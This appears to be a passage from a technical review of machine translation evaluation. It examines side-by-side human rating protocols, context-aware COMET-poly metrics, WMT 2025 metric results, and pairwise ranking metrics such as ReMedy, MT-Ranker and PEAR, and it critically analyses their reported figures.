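Song and colleagues tested whether a second translation also helps experts who mark errors. Their material was news text from WMT 2023, with 377 segments (passages of one or more sentences) from Chinese into English and 104 from English into German. For each language direction they chose five pairs of systems that an automatic metric rated as close in quality. Professional translators judged the translations in three ways:

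- They marked MQM errors in one translation at a time.
- They marked MQM errors in two translations side by side.
- They saw two translations side by side and said which was better, or much better, or that they were about the same, without marking errors.

The same three raters judged each translation in all three ways. Song and colleagues then used Krippendorff's alpha to measure how well the raters agreed on which translation in a pair was better. Like kappa, alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

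| | MQM, one at a time | MQM, side by side | Preference only, side by side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese–English, all pairs | 0.218 | 0.251 | 0.238 |
| English–German, all pairs | 0.235 | 0.359 | 0.240 |
| Chinese–English, top two systems | 0.156 | 0.241 | 0.206 |
| English–German, top two systems | 0.115 | 0.264 | 0.160 |
| Chinese–English, shortest third of segments | 0.218 | 0.315 | 0.297 |
| Chinese–English, longest third of segments | 0.202 | 0.171 | 0.208 |

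Agreement was low throughout, and Song and colleagues acknowledge that the overall gains were not significant for expert raters. The gains were larger for the two best systems, where differences are hardest to see. For long Chinese–English segments, marking errors side by side lowered agreement, which fits Bojar and colleagues' finding about sentence length.

Side-by-side rating had a much larger effect on the error marks. If two translations contain the same faulty phrase, a consistent rater should mark it in both. Chinese–English raters did this for 27% of such errors when they worked on one translation at a time, and for 67.5% when they saw the two side by side. In English–German, the share rose from 45% to 79%.

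Only about half of that improvement can come from having the two translations on one screen. Consistency also rose between systems that the raters had never seen side by side, from 27% to 47% in Chinese–English and from 46% to 64% in English–German. Song and colleagues suggest that working with pairs sharpened the raters' standards overall. They list another possible reason among the study's limitations. The single-translation marks date from 2023 and the side-by-side marks from 2024, so the raters had another year of practice and had already worked through the same translations once.

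Raters also gave tied scores more often when they marked translations side by side. In Chinese–English, two translations tied in 17% of cases, compared with 7% when raters marked them separately. Some of the score differences in ordinary MQM therefore probably come from errors that a rater caught in one translation but missed in the other.

As the evaluability hypothesis predicted, raters who saw outputs side by side marked more major accuracy errors in Chinese–English, but not in English–German. Part of the increase came from raters relabelling errors previously marked as terminology or style. But when Song and colleagues checked 50 segments from one system, they found that many of the accuracy errors had not been marked at all in the earlier round.

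The choice of method had little effect on which system was judged better. Both kinds of MQM put all ten pairs of systems in the same order. The preference-only method reversed one English–German pair, by a margin that was not significant. It cost about a third less than MQM and may be enough for someone who only wants to know which of two systems is better.

### Up to four outputs per screen

Contrastive ESA, the protocol that WMT built on in 2026, extends this to more than two outputs. Raters mark errors and give scores as in ESA, but they do this for every translation on the screen and score in steps of 5. Each part of the scale has a description. For example, 45–60 means the translation is usable only after substantial revision, and 65–80 means it needs light proofreading. Raters can also return to earlier screens and change their scores.

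Zouhar and colleagues first tested the new instructions in a small trial with four translations of each document, showing raters one translation at a time. The average gap between two raters' scores for the same translation was 15.9 points under the old ESA protocol and 13.4 under the new one. Clearer descriptions of the scale thus reduced disagreement even without comparison, much as knowing the range of distortion helped Hsee's students. The new protocol took slightly longer, at 167 seconds per segment compared with 151.

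The main experiment used 97 English segments from 38 documents (news, social media posts and videos) and ten Japanese translations of each, nine by machines and one by a professional translator. Two of the ten appeared twice, to check whether raters would give the same translation the same score. Raters saw the resulting twelve translations of each document one, two, three or four at a time. Each rater saw all twelve for a given document under only one of these arrangements, and two different sets of professional translators each did the whole task.

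| Outputs per screen | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time per segment (seconds) | 77.8 | 55.4 | 53.7 | 59.3 |
| Disagreement between raters (points) | 20.0 | 19.0 | 17.0 | 19.0 |
| Raters' disagreement with themselves (points) | 9.7 | 14.1 | 10.5 | 8.4 |
| Ranking stability (tau-b) | 0.802 | 0.786 | 0.813 | 0.797 |
| Errors marked per segment | 1.9 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.6 |

The clearest result is that raters needed 31% less time per translated segment when they saw three outputs at once, presumably because they read the source only once. Most of the saving came with the second output, and adding a fourth slowed them down again. With three outputs, the time per segment fell from 81.1 to 43.0 seconds for news but stayed about the same for social media posts (55.4 and 55.7 seconds).

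The quality of the scores improved less. Disagreement between raters fell by 3 points with three outputs, but only by 1 with two or four. Raters' disagreement with themselves rose slightly with three outputs and from 9.7 to 14.1 with two. Zouhar and colleagues also measured ranking stability by ranking the systems on random parts of the data and comparing each ranking with the one from all the data. Stability barely changed. They recommend three outputs per screen, which gave the shortest time, the lowest disagreement between raters and the highest stability.

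Who the raters are seems to matter more than how many outputs they see at once. With one output per screen, disagreement was 13.4 points in the small trial and 20.0 in the main experiment, which used the same protocol but different raters and a different selection of translations.

The drop in marked errors is surprising, because raters are shown several translations partly so that an error in one helps them notice errors in another. Perhaps raters who see a single translation also mark wording that they would accept after seeing the alternatives. Raters might also read each translation less carefully when they see several, and the counts alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

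### Whether the neighbours bias the score

Zouhar and colleagues tested three ways the rest of the screen might distort a score. Position made almost no difference, since translations in the first column received much the same spread of scores as those in the other columns. The order was random in any case.

A translation might score lower when the others on the screen are worded like it, because a rater who has found an error in one knows to look for it in the next. To test this, Zouhar and colleagues compared a system's scores when the other translations were worded more like its own with its scores when they were worded less like its own. Scores beside the more similar translations ranged from 0.4 points higher to 1.1 points lower, and averaged 0.2 points lower.

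The only consistent bias was the half-point drop in an output's score when it appeared beside a stronger one. The drop ranged from 0.2 to 1.4 points and was largest on screens with three outputs, the arrangement that Zouhar and colleagues recommend. Randomly assigning outputs to screens spreads the effect evenly across systems, so it should not favour any of them in the long run. It could matter if some systems' outputs regularly appeared beside stronger ones, since the two best systems were only 0.6 points apart with three outputs per screen.

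Half a point may also be an underestimate. Zouhar and colleagues measured the neighbours' strength by the scores raters gave them. If those scores came from the same screen, a rater in a generous mood would have raised both the neighbours' scores and the translation's own, which would hide part of the contrast.

### Calibration or compression

All these tests compare screens with the same number of outputs, so they cannot detect a change that affects every translation on the screen. All ten systems scored higher when raters saw more than one output, and this increase was much larger than half a point.

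| Outputs per screen | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score of the ten systems | 72.9 | 79.7 | 76.9 | 76.8 |
| Score of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model | 80.4 | 85.4 | 83.2 | 82.5 |
| Score of Laniqo, the lowest-scoring system | 58.0 | 68.7 | 64.5 | 66.0 |
| Average gap between two outputs on the same screen | | 14.7 | 12.9 | 15.0 |
| Average gap between two outputs on different screens | 22.2 | 18.9 | 17.8 | 19.6 |

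Laniqo's average score rose from "usable only after substantial revision" to "needs light proofreading" when raters saw its translations in pairs instead of singly. Although the scale is absolute, the scores depend on how the translations are displayed.

The last two rows show that raters gave more similar scores to translations on the same screen than to translations on different screens. Since translations were assigned to screens at random, the real differences in quality should be about the same in both cases. Zouhar and colleagues take the smaller gaps as a sign of greater consistency. On this view, a rater's standards drift from one screen to the next. The drift adds random error to the gap between scores on different screens, but it cancels within one screen, like the shared error in Thurstone's law. The smaller gaps could instead come from compression, where raters hesitate to give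 very different scores to translations they see together, shrinking the real differences along with the random ones.

The system averages help separate these explanations. Drift is random, so it should largely average out over 97 segments. If comparison had only removed drift, the gap between two systems' averages would be about the same in every arrangement. But the gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Laniqo was 22.4 points with one output per screen, between 16 and 17 with two or four, and 18.7 with three, so at least part of the effect looks like compression. Zouhar and colleagues report that the overall distribution of scores was the same in every arrangement, so raters did not simply use less of the scale. Instead, the differences between systems narrowed, and a ranking depends on those differences.

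This weakens the case that raters agreed better. Disagreement is measured in points, so it can fall merely because scores move closer together. With three outputs, it fell by 15%, while the gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Laniqo fell by 17%. Ranking stability depends only on the order of the systems, so compressing the scores evenly would not affect it, and it rose only from 0.802 to 0.813. A more direct test would count how often two raters put the same two translations in the same order, separately for pairs shown on the same screen and pairs shown on different screens.

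## Translation metrics that read other translations of the same source

Züfle and colleagues tested whether a trained metric, like a human rater, does better when it can compare several translations. They modified COMET, a popular translation metric, to use other translations of the same source when it scores a translation.

### How COMET scores one translation

Zouhar, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET*, put COMET's success down to its starting point, a language model that has already learned from text in many languages. COMET's developers then train this model further on human quality scores. The version that works without a reference scores a translation in four steps:

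1. An encoder (a neural network that turns text into numbers) converts the source s into a list of numbers, its embedding sᵉ. It separately converts the translation t into tᵉ. Texts with similar meanings tend to get similar embeddings, even in different languages.
2. The program compares the two embeddings number by number. It computes their absolute differences |sᵉ − tᵉ| and their products sᵉ * tᵉ.
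3. It joins the four lists into one long vector, g(s, t) = ⟨sᵉ, tᵉ, |sᵉ − tᵉ|, sᵉ * tᵉ⟩.
4. A regression head, which is a small neural network, turns this vector into a single score.

Züfle and colleagues use the encoder XLM-RoBERTa large, whose embeddings have 1,024 numbers, so g(s, t) has 4,096. Training adjusts the encoder and the head together to reduce the squared difference between the metric's score and the human score.

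The encoder processes the source and the translation separately, so they can only be compared in later steps. Untranslated text is a problem for this design. If a system copies the source, the two embeddings are identical and every difference between them is zero, as it ideally would be for a translation with exactly the same meaning.

### Adding another translation

The new metric, COMET-poly-cand, appends three more lists to the vector for each context candidate tᵢ:

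⟨tᵢᵉ, |tᵢᵉ − tᵉ|, tᵢᵉ * tᵉ⟩

Each context candidate therefore adds 3,072 numbers, and the regression head learns from the human scores what to do with them.

Suppose embeddings had only two numbers. The permit sentence has the embedding (0.9, 0.4), translation A has (0.8, 0.5), and translation B, which has the wrong price, has (0.8, 0.1). To score B alone, COMET uses the embeddings of the permit sentence and B, their differences (0.1, 0.3) and their products (0.72, 0.04). With A as a context candidate, the vector also contains A's embedding, the differences between A and B (0, 0.4) and their products (0.64, 0.05). A and B have the same first number but differ on the second. Real embeddings are harder to interpret, but the head gets the same kind of information.

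An absolute difference is the same whichever translation contains the error. The vector also has no direct comparison between the source and A, although it contains both embeddings and the head could learn to compare them. So the added features make it easy to detect that two translations disagree but harder to tell which one is wrong, which the metric must do to rank them.

Each context candidate has its own place in the vector, so a model needs exactly as many context candidates as it was trained with. Züfle and colleagues choose the candidates either at random or by similarity to t, which they measure with a separate embedding model.

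### Scoring several translations at once, and using known scores

The basic version scores only t. A second version scores t and the context candidates jointly, giving each its own score, and training minimises the average squared error over all of them.

Joint scoring saves time because each pass through the network gives two scores. On one Nvidia H100 chip, the joint version took 3.5 seconds to produce 1,000 scores, compared with 4.4 seconds for the original COMET and 6.9 seconds for the basic version with one context candidate.

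Most of the computation happens in the encoder, so a program that stores embeddings can avoid most of the extra computation in any version. Suppose ten translations of one source each need a score, with one of the other translations as context. Encoding the source, the translation and the context for every score takes 30 encodings. Encoding each text once and reusing the embeddings takes 11, the same number as scoring the ten translations without context.

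The third version also receives the human score of each context candidate. It suits a developer testing a new system on a benchmark where raters have already scored other systems' translations.

Züfle and colleagues built another metric, COMET-poly-ic, for the more common case where nobody has other translations of the source. It searches earlier WMT data for a similar source sentence and adds that sentence, its translation and the translation's human score to the vector. The vector has the same kind of comparison features for both the source and the translation. The metric's scores depend on which examples the search finds, so they treat any change to the collection or the search method as creating a new metric whose scores can't be compared with the old ones.

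### Results on the WMT 2024 data

Züfle and colleagues trained all the versions on 600,000 translations with Direct Assessment scores from WMT competitions up to 2023. They tested them on translations from WMT 2024 in eleven language pairs, with ESA scores, and averaged the results over the pairs. A text version of the paper gives the size of the test set as 105 segments. This is probably 10⁵ with the superscript formatting lost, because 105 would leave fewer than ten segments per language pair, too few for these correlations to be meaningful.

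| What the metric reads besides s and t | Pearson | Tau-b | MAE | Tau-b with a reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the baseline) | 0.105 | 0.079 | 30.2 | 0.166 |
| The most similar other translation | 0.160 | 0.127 | 28.5 | 0.180 |
| The same, scoring both jointly | 0.167 | 0.113 | 28.8 | 0.172 |
| The same, with its human score | 0.267 | 0.207 | 21.9 | 0.243 |
| A random other translation | 0.163 | 0.118 | 29.0 | 0.175 |
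| The same, scoring both jointly | 0.163 | 0.100 | 29.3 | 0.163 |
| The same, with its human score | 0.234 | 0.185 | 22.9 | 0.229 |
| A scored translation of a similar source (COMET-poly-ic) | 0.141 | 0.116 | 27.3 | 0.247 |

Giving the metric one other translation of the same source raised its Pearson correlation with human scores by about half, to 0.160, which still accounts for less than 3% of the variance in those scores.

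Züfle and colleagues report in their abstract that tau-b rises from 0.079 to 0.118, but the higher figure in their main results table is 0.127. The abstract uses the result for a random context candidate, and the table uses the result for the most similar one. In a third set of results, tau-b falls steadily from 0.118 with the most similar translation to 0.107 with the fifth most similar. However, the figures there for the most similar translation are identical to those listed elsewhere for a random one, so one of the labels is probably wrong. All the figures are well above the baseline, so the mix-up affects only the claim that similar translations help more than others. The evidence for that claim was thin anyway, and the random candidate even has a slightly higher Pearson correlation than the most similar one (0.163 against 0.160).

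Similarity matters more when the metric also receives the human score, probably because two similar translations usually deserve similar scores.

Adding a reference to the baseline raised tau-b by 0.087, compared with 0.048 for adding the most similar translation. Once the metric had a reference, the other translation added only 0.014, so the two seem to expose many of the same errors. Scoring two random candidates jointly did slightly worse than the baseline.

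Züfle and colleagues consider scored examples less informative than other translations of the same source. That holds without a reference, where COMET-poly-ic, the metric that reads scored examples, has a tau-b of 0.116. With a reference it reaches 0.247, far above the 0.180 of the metric that reads another translation and about level with the 0.243 of the version that also gets the human score. A fairer comparison is between the two metrics that receive human scores. Without a reference, the one that reads a scored translation of the same source has a much higher tau-b, 0.207 against 0.116.

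### Adding more than one

Extra context candidates helped further, but the gains shrank after the second. The version with human scores follows the same pattern for correlation, while its average error keeps falling:

| Scored context candidates | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tau-b | 0.207 | 0.229 | 0.230 | 0.235 | 0.233 |
| MAE | 21.9 | 17.3 | 16.0 | 14.0 | 13.7 |

Adding candidates beyond the second hardly improves the metric's ranking of translations, but its scores keep getting closer to the raters' scores. This looks like scale calibration, since five human scores for translations of the same sentence are a good guide to the range of the sixth score, regardless of the sixth translation's content.

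COMET-poly-ic did not improve with more examples. Its tau-b was 0.116 with one example, 0.114 with three, and 0.075 with five, the last slightly below the baseline. Züfle and colleagues suggest that later examples are less relevant because they are less similar to the sentence.

### Which translations gained

The table splits the test set at the median human score. Most of the improvement came from poor translations. For these, a bad context candidate helps about as much as a good one, by both tau-b and Pearson correlation.

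| Tau-b | Baseline | With the best other translation | With the worst other translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translations above the median | 0.036 | 0.048 | 0.039 |
| Translations below the median | 0.100 | 0.158 | 0.157 |

For translations above the median, the metric was close to useless with or without help.

Züfle and colleagues then looked at the individual translations whose scores improved most. Besides wrong numbers, such as the "1/3" that became "2/3", they found three kinds of failure:

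| Failure | Human score | Baseline | With another translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short social media post copied instead of translated into Hindi | 2.0 | 87.8 | −0.8 |
| Two Czech versions of the same post, with a paragraph explaining the choice | 2.0 | 66.6 | 0.0 |
| A refusal, in English, to translate a joke into Russian | 5.0 | 87.1 | 28.6 |

The other translations did not have the same defects, and Züfle and colleagues think these translations acted as substitute references. That is plausible for the copied post, whose embedding is identical to the source's. A real Hindi translation would probably have a slightly different embedding, and the extra features would record the difference.

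These errors are so obvious that a bilingual reader could spot them without a second translation, and a better metric might be able to as well. Züfle and colleagues raise this possibility when they discuss why, in the same test, a prompted language model did not benefit from other translations.

A translation's score can also stay high when the metric reads a second translation containing a detail that the first omits. Züfle and colleagues released their models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, with sample scores on the models' pages. One sample is an English sentence about goats' rectangular pupils, which give them a field of vision of up to 320 degrees. The Czech translation leaves out the number and says that goats can see almost all around them without turning their heads. *COMET-poly-base-wmt25*, which reads only the source and this translation, gives it 77.6. *COMET-poly-cand1-wmt25*,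 which also reads a second Czech translation that includes the 320 degrees, gives the first one 88.8.

The two models were trained separately, so the second translation may not have caused the rise. To isolate its effect, someone would have to keep the model fixed and replace the second translation with one that also omits the number.

### How much of the gain is about the translation itself

These correlations pool translations of different sources, so some of the gain may come from recognising difficult sentences. Züfle and colleagues didn't test this within single sources, but one of their controls gives some idea of the effect.

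The control predicts the score of t by averaging the baseline's scores for the k other translations most similar to t, without scoring t itself. With five neighbours it had a Pearson correlation of 0.085 and a tau-b of 0.057, compared with the baseline's 0.105 and 0.079. So the baseline's scores for other translations were nearly as good a guide to the quality of t as its score for t. This is partly because similar translations tend to have similar quality, but much of what the baseline had learned must concern the source, or features that all translations of the source share.

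The averaging control did slightly worse than the baseline, so the other translation can't be helping only by smoothing out noise in the baseline's scores. COMET-poly-cand must be getting information from the other translation that those scores don't contain.

Pooling is a more serious concern for the version that receives human scores. A metric could do well on the pooled test by returning the context candidate's human score unchanged, because translations of a hard sentence tend to get low scores and translations of an easy one high scores. If one rater scored both translations, both scores would also reflect that rater's harshness. But a metric that copied the scores could not tell which translation is better. Züfle and colleagues did not include copying as a control, so we cannot tell how much of the rise from 0.079 to 0.207 copying alone could produce.

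### A weak baseline

The baseline had an average error of 30.2 points on a 100-point scale and gave a refusal 87 points. A prompted language model with no other translations to read had a tau-b of 0.199 on the same data. Züfle and colleagues say they left out various tricks that developers use to improve COMET, to keep the comparison clean. It is unclear whether another translation still helps a better-trained metric.

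Some models had extra training on 10,000 biomedical translations, and Züfle and colleagues tested those models on WMT 2024 too, which gives a partial answer.

| Training data | Tau-b, baseline | Tau-b, with another translation | Gain | MAE, baseline | MAE, with another translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMT | 0.079 | 0.127 | 0.048 | 30.2 | 28.5 |
| WMT, then biomedical | 0.132 | 0.175 | 0.043 | 11.6 | 12.0 |
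| WMT and biomedical together | 0.187 | 0.195 | 0.008 | 15.6 | 15.9 |

Adding the biomedical data from the start raised the baseline's tau-b by 0.108, more than twice the gain from adding another translation. It is unclear why so little extra data made such a difference. The strongest baseline gained almost nothing from the other translation, and the average error increased slightly in both new conditions.

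Three conditions are too few to show a trend, and the middle one kept nearly all of the gain. Still, the headline result comes from the condition with the weakest baseline.

### The 2025 competition

WMT's 2025 competition offered a better test, because its main measure for single segments compares only translations of the same source. Züfle and colleagues entered three metrics, after training them on WMT data up to 2024:

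- Polycand-1 reads one other translation.
- Polycand-2 reads two, from other systems in the competition.
- Polyic-3 reads three scored translations of similar sources.

Lavie and colleagues collected human scores only for the half of the inputs whose translations differed most from one another, so the other translations were unlikely to be near-copies of the one being scored. This should have suited a metric that compares translations.

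The table shows averages over the fourteen language pairs with references. The first column of figures is the share of translation pairs that the metric judged correctly, including ties. The second is soft pairwise accuracy for whole systems.

| Metric | What it reads | Pairs of translations | Pairs of systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| YiSi-1 | The translation and a reference | 0.558 | 0.791 |
| MetricX-25-QE | The source and the translation | 0.524 | 0.681 |
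| Polycand-2 | The source, the translation and two others | 0.506 | 0.626 |
| Polyic-3 | The source, the translation and three scored examples | 0.503 | 0.607 |
| Polycand-1 | The source, the translation and one other | 0.501 | 0.606 |
| Sentinel-cand | The translation only | 0.494 | 0.572 |
| COMETKiwi | The source and the translation | 0.484 | 0.526 |
| Sentinel-src | The source only | 0.193 | 0.509 |

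Sentinel-src gives every translation of a source the same score, so it is right only when the human scores tie. Its accuracy of 0.193 therefore implies that about 19% of the pairs were ties. A metric that ordered translations at random and never predicted a tie would be right on about half of the remaining pairs, or 40% of all pairs. Polycand-2 is about 10 percentage points above that level, and YiSi-1 is about 16 points above it.

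Adding a second context candidate raised the score by half a percentage point, the difference between Polycand-2 and Polycand-1. The gain from the first is unknown because no team entered a matched metric without context candidates. Züfle and colleagues had planned to submit such a baseline, but each team could enter only three models.

COMETKiwi is a poor substitute for the missing baseline because, although it scores one translation at a time without a reference, it uses a different encoder and its WMT training data end in 2019. Polycand-2's five additional years of human scores could explain the 0.022 gap between the two metrics. Polyic-3 has the same training data as the two Polycand metrics and reads no other translations of the source, yet its result falls between theirs.

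Sentinel-cand does not read the source, so it can only judge whether a text looks like a good translation in general. Still, Polycand-2, which reads the source and two alternative translations, beat it by only 0.012. The gap was 0.003 (0.495 against 0.492) in the two language pairs without references, English–Italian and English–Maasai.

MetricX-25-QE also scores one translation at a time without a reference, and it did better than all three. It is a much larger model, built on a language model with 12 billion parameters. On this test, using a larger model helped more than giving a small one more translations, but this doesn't show that context candidates are useless.

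YiSi-1 is not trained on human scores. It measures how close in meaning a translation's words are to those of a reference. Even the simpler chrF, which counts shared character sequences, reached 0.554. One trusted translation was far more useful here than two of unknown quality, although reference-based metrics of this kind had looked outdated in earlier competitions. Lavie and colleagues suggest several possible causes for the reversal, including harder and longer source texts and a wider range of languages.

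### Failures that several systems share

Lavie and colleagues also tested how well metrics detect catastrophic translations, defined as those with a human score below 10. This should be the best case for COMET-poly-cand, since its gains in the 2024 test came mainly from detecting failed translations. They measured detection with F1, which combines the share of flagged translations that are catastrophic with the share of catastrophic translations that are flagged. Each metric uses the threshold that gives it the highest F1.

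| | English–Egyptian Arabic | English–Bhojpuri | English–Serbian |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second human rater | 98% | 78% | 86% |
| COMETKiwi | 84% | 58% | 55% |
| Polycand-1 | 80% | 53% | 39% |
| Polycand-2 | 80% | 48% | 48% |
| Lowest of all the metrics | 76% | 18% | 7% |

COMETKiwi, with no other translations to compare, did better than both Polycand metrics in all three language pairs.

Shared errors are a likely reason in Arabic, where systems often produced Modern Standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian dialect. A metric that flags every translation has an F1 of 2p/(1 + p), where p is the share of translations that are catastrophic. Many metrics, including the source-only sentinel, have an F1 of exactly 76%, which suggests that they flag everything and that p is about 61%. If so, another translation picked at random would probably have the same defect, and comparing the two would not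 reveal it.

That explanation fails for Serbian, where some systems used the Latin script instead of Cyrillic. The lowest F1 of 7% means that at most about 4% of the translations were catastrophic, so the other translations should usually have been sound. Yet Polycand-1 had its worst result relative to COMETKiwi on Serbian. Perhaps a multilingual encoder gives the same sentence similar embeddings in both scripts. The features that compare translations would then be close to those for two good translations.

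Reading other translations also didn't stop the metrics from overrating systems that had learned to score well on metrics. Some teams use metrics like COMET as a training signal, so their systems learn to produce translations that such metrics score too highly. When Lavie and colleagues removed these systems and kept mainly general-purpose language models and public translation services, agreement on system rankings rose from 0.606 to 0.684 for Polycand-1 and from 0.626 to 0.687 for Polycand-2. It rose by only 0.025 for COMETKiwi and hardly changed for YiSi-1.

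### What a cleaner test would need

The missing comparison could be run with the released models. The baseline and the version with one context candidate both use WMT data up to 2024, and the human scores from the 2025 competition are public. Scoring the 2025 translations with both models and counting only pairs with the same source would show what the other translation adds when information about the source alone cannot improve the result.

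In the 2026 competition, raters saw three translations per screen. *Hy-MT3* describes the official measure for single segments as a screen-based Pairwise Difference Pearson, which, judging by the name, compares translations from the same screen. A metric that reads those same three translations could agree better with the raters just by reproducing their half-point contrast effect. Giving the metric two translations of the same source from a different screen would help rule this out, because those can still expose an error but could not have influenced the rater's score.

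## Models trained to compare two or more candidates

COMET-poly reads other translations, but it learns to predict the human score of one translation at a time. A developer can instead train a model on which of two candidates the raters preferred, or by how much. When judging, some models trained this way still read one candidate at a time, while others read the candidates together.

### Learning from comparisons, scoring alone

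Comparisons are a cleaner training signal than scores when one rater scored both translations, because that rater's harshness cancels out in the difference. They can also need fewer judgements than the fifteen per translation that a reliable DA score takes. Moosa, Zhang and Yin (2024) note in *MT-Ranker* that researchers who only needed to know which of two translations was better have used one judgement per translation, as long as the gap was large.

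According to *PEAR*, COMET-RANK (2020) already learned from comparisons while scoring single translations. Tan and Monz (2025), in *ReMedy*, took the same approach with a method that developers use to train reward models for chatbots. Their metric reads the source, one translation and, if available, a reference, and returns a number r. In training, it scores two translations of the same source separately, and the Bradley–Terry model of 1952 turns the two numbers into the probability that raters prefer the first:

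P(a preferred to b) = σ(rₐ − rᵦ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Using σ(rₐ − rᵦ) as the probability that raters prefer A is close to Thurstone's law, with a slightly different curve and the same spread for every pair. If the metric gives A 2.0 and B 0.5, the probability is σ(1.5) = 0.82. Training tries to reduce the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the raters' choice. In this example, the loss is 0.20 if they chose A and 1.70 if they chose B. ReMedy also subtracts the gap between the two human ratings from rₐ − rᵦ before applying σ, so the metric must score a good and a bad translation further apart than two similar ones.

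Training on this loss alone pushed the scores up to an average of 17.18, whatever the input. Niu, He and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Absolute to Relative* why such scores keep growing. The slope of the loss with respect to the gap between the two scores is σ(rₐ − rᵦ) − 1, which is negative for every finite gap. Training can therefore always reduce the loss by widening the gap, even for pairs that the model already orders correctly. The loss also doesn't fix the overall level of the scores, because adding a constant to both leaves it unchanged.

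Tan and Monz added a penalty for scores above 3 or below −3. In a version with 2 billion parameters, the average score fell to 1.33. Accuracy on WMT 2022 data, averaged over pairs of systems and pairs of translations, rose from 65.9% to 72.9%. Using the gap between human scores as a margin had a much smaller effect, raising accuracy on translation pairs by 0.3 points and lowering it on system pairs by 1.1.

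To test the effect of the training signal, Tan and Monz built a version of ReMedy on the same network as COMET-22-DA, a metric that learns to predict human scores. This version ordered 85.8% of system pairs and 55.4% of translation pairs correctly, compared with 82.8% and 54.5% for COMET-22-DA. Nearly all of the gain on translation pairs comes from English–Russian (52.2% against 49.5%), since the two metrics are within 0.1 points of each other on English–German and Chinese–English. Another team trained COMET-22-DA, so its training data and settings may also differ.

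ReMedy's scores don't depend on the pool of candidates, because it scores each candidate separately. It also takes little compute to use. Scoring ten translations of a sentence takes ten runs of the network, while a model that compares two translations at a time needs 45 runs to cover every pair.

### A choice between two translations

Metrics that compare two translations are older than COMET. According to Moosa and colleagues, Ye, Zhou and Lin proposed the first one in 2007, arguing that raters agree more on rankings than on scores. Their metric computed features for each translation separately. Duh (2008) added features computed from the pair and compared ranking with scoring. Guzmán and colleagues extended this work in 2014 with tree-based features drawn from the reference and both translations, and in 2015 they trained neural networks on word embeddings. All of these metrics needed a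 reference.

MT-Ranker receives a single text containing the source, "Translation 0" and "Translation 1". An encoder processes the whole text at once, so the words of one translation can affect how the network represents the other, which cannot happen in COMET-poly. MT-Ranker averages the encoder's output into one vector, and a final layer uses that vector to compute the probability that the second translation is better.

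Its standard training uses no human quality judgements and has three stages:

1. The model learns to prefer a sentence that follows from the source over one that does not, using a multilingual dataset of such sentences.
2. It learns to tell a human translation from a machine translation, on the assumption that the human one is better.
3. It learns from artificial pairs. Some are machine translations that an older metric, BERTScore, has compared with a reference. Others pair a good translation with a damaged copy, made by dropping or replacing 15% of the words or by translating the text into French and back.

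The third stage contributed most. On WMT 2020 data, the largest MT-Ranker had an average tau of 0.220 for translations into English, compared with 0.176 for the best earlier reference-free metric, which was trained on human scores. For translations from English, the figures were 0.522 and 0.484.

That test only included pairs whose DA scores differed by at least 25 points, so it provides little evidence about pairs of similar quality, where a binary choice is weakest. MT-Ranker's training label is 0 if the first translation is better and 1 otherwise, so a pair of equal quality would count as a win for the second. Ties are common in human scores, making up about 19% of pairs in the 2025 competition.

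A user could treat probabilities near 0.5 as ties, but a model might return 0.5 because two translations are equally good or because it cannot determine which is better. The probability also doesn't measure how much better one translation is than the other. A model can assign a 99% probability that a translation with one misplaced comma is worse than the same translation without the error.

### Predicting the difference

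The PEAR metric predicts a number instead of a choice. Its target for two translations a and b is the difference between their human scores, Δ* = yₐ − yᵦ. A tie is simply a difference of 0. The network works in four steps:

1. It joins the source and the two translations into one sequence, and the encoder reads them all together.
2. It averages the encoder's output over the words of each text, which gives three vectors, hₛ, hₐ and hᵦ.
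3. For each translation it builds the vector ⟨h, h * hₛ, |h − hₛ|⟩, which compares the translation with the source. The same small network turns each of these two vectors into a number, uₐ or uᵦ.
4. It returns Δₐᵦ = α(uₐ − uᵦ), where α is a positive scaling factor that it learns in training.

Unlike COMET-poly's absolute differences, PEAR's last step keeps the sign.

Swapping the two translations should reverse the sign of the answer and leave its size unchanged. The subtraction in step 4 would guarantee this if uₐ and uᵦ did not depend on the order of the texts. They do, because the encoder reads everything as one sequence. The developers therefore run each training pair in both orders and add a penalty when the two answers do not cancel:

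L = ℓ(Δₐᵦ − Δ*) + 0.1 × (Δₐᵦ + Δᵦₐ)²

The function ℓ is the Huber loss. It equals ½e² for an error e of up to 4.5 points and grows linearly for larger errors, as 4.5 × (|e| − 2.25).

The MQM scores for the permit sentence are 0 for A and −5 for B. An invented translation D has three major errors and a score of −15. The predictions below are hypothetical PEAR outputs.

| | A and B | A and D |
|---|---|---|
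| Human difference Δ* | 5 | 15 |
| Prediction with A first | 3.5 | 5 |
| Prediction with A second | −3.1 | −9 |
| Error with A first | −1.5 | −10 |
| Huber loss | 1.125 | 34.875 |
| Half the squared error, for comparison | 1.125 | 50 |
| Sum of the two predictions | 0.4 | −4 |
| Swap penalty | 0.016 | 1.6 |
| Total loss | 1.141 | 36.475 |

The Huber loss limits the influence of pairs the model gets badly wrong. Past 4.5 points, every extra point of error adds the same amount to the loss, whereas with squared error each extra point adds more than the last. The swap penalty is useful only in combination with the first term, since a model that always output 0 would incur no penalty.

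The penalty reduced the amount by which the two orders failed to cancel from 19.6% to 1.4% of the size of a typical difference between systems. A user can also run both orders and average them, which for A and B gives (3.5 + 3.1)/2 = 3.3. This makes the reversal exact but doubles the computation, and it raised PEAR's agreement with human raters by only 0.2 points. In minimum Bayes risk decoding, the nearly exact reversal halves the number of comparisons.

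### The matched test

The PEAR paper compares its metric with one that scores a single translation at a time but has the same network, data and settings. The comparison uses WMT 2024 translations with MQM scores for English–German, English–Spanish and Japanese–Chinese. Average agreement in the table is the mean of soft pairwise accuracy for whole systems and pairwise accuracy for translations of the same source, both in percent. In half of the rows, the training data includes about 2 million extra pairs with synthetic labels based on errors marked by GPT-4.1-mini.

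| Parameters | Training labels | One translation at a time | PEAR | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 560 million | Human | 68.6 | 69.4 | 0.8 |
| 560 million | Human and synthetic | 69.0 | 70.0 | 1.0 |
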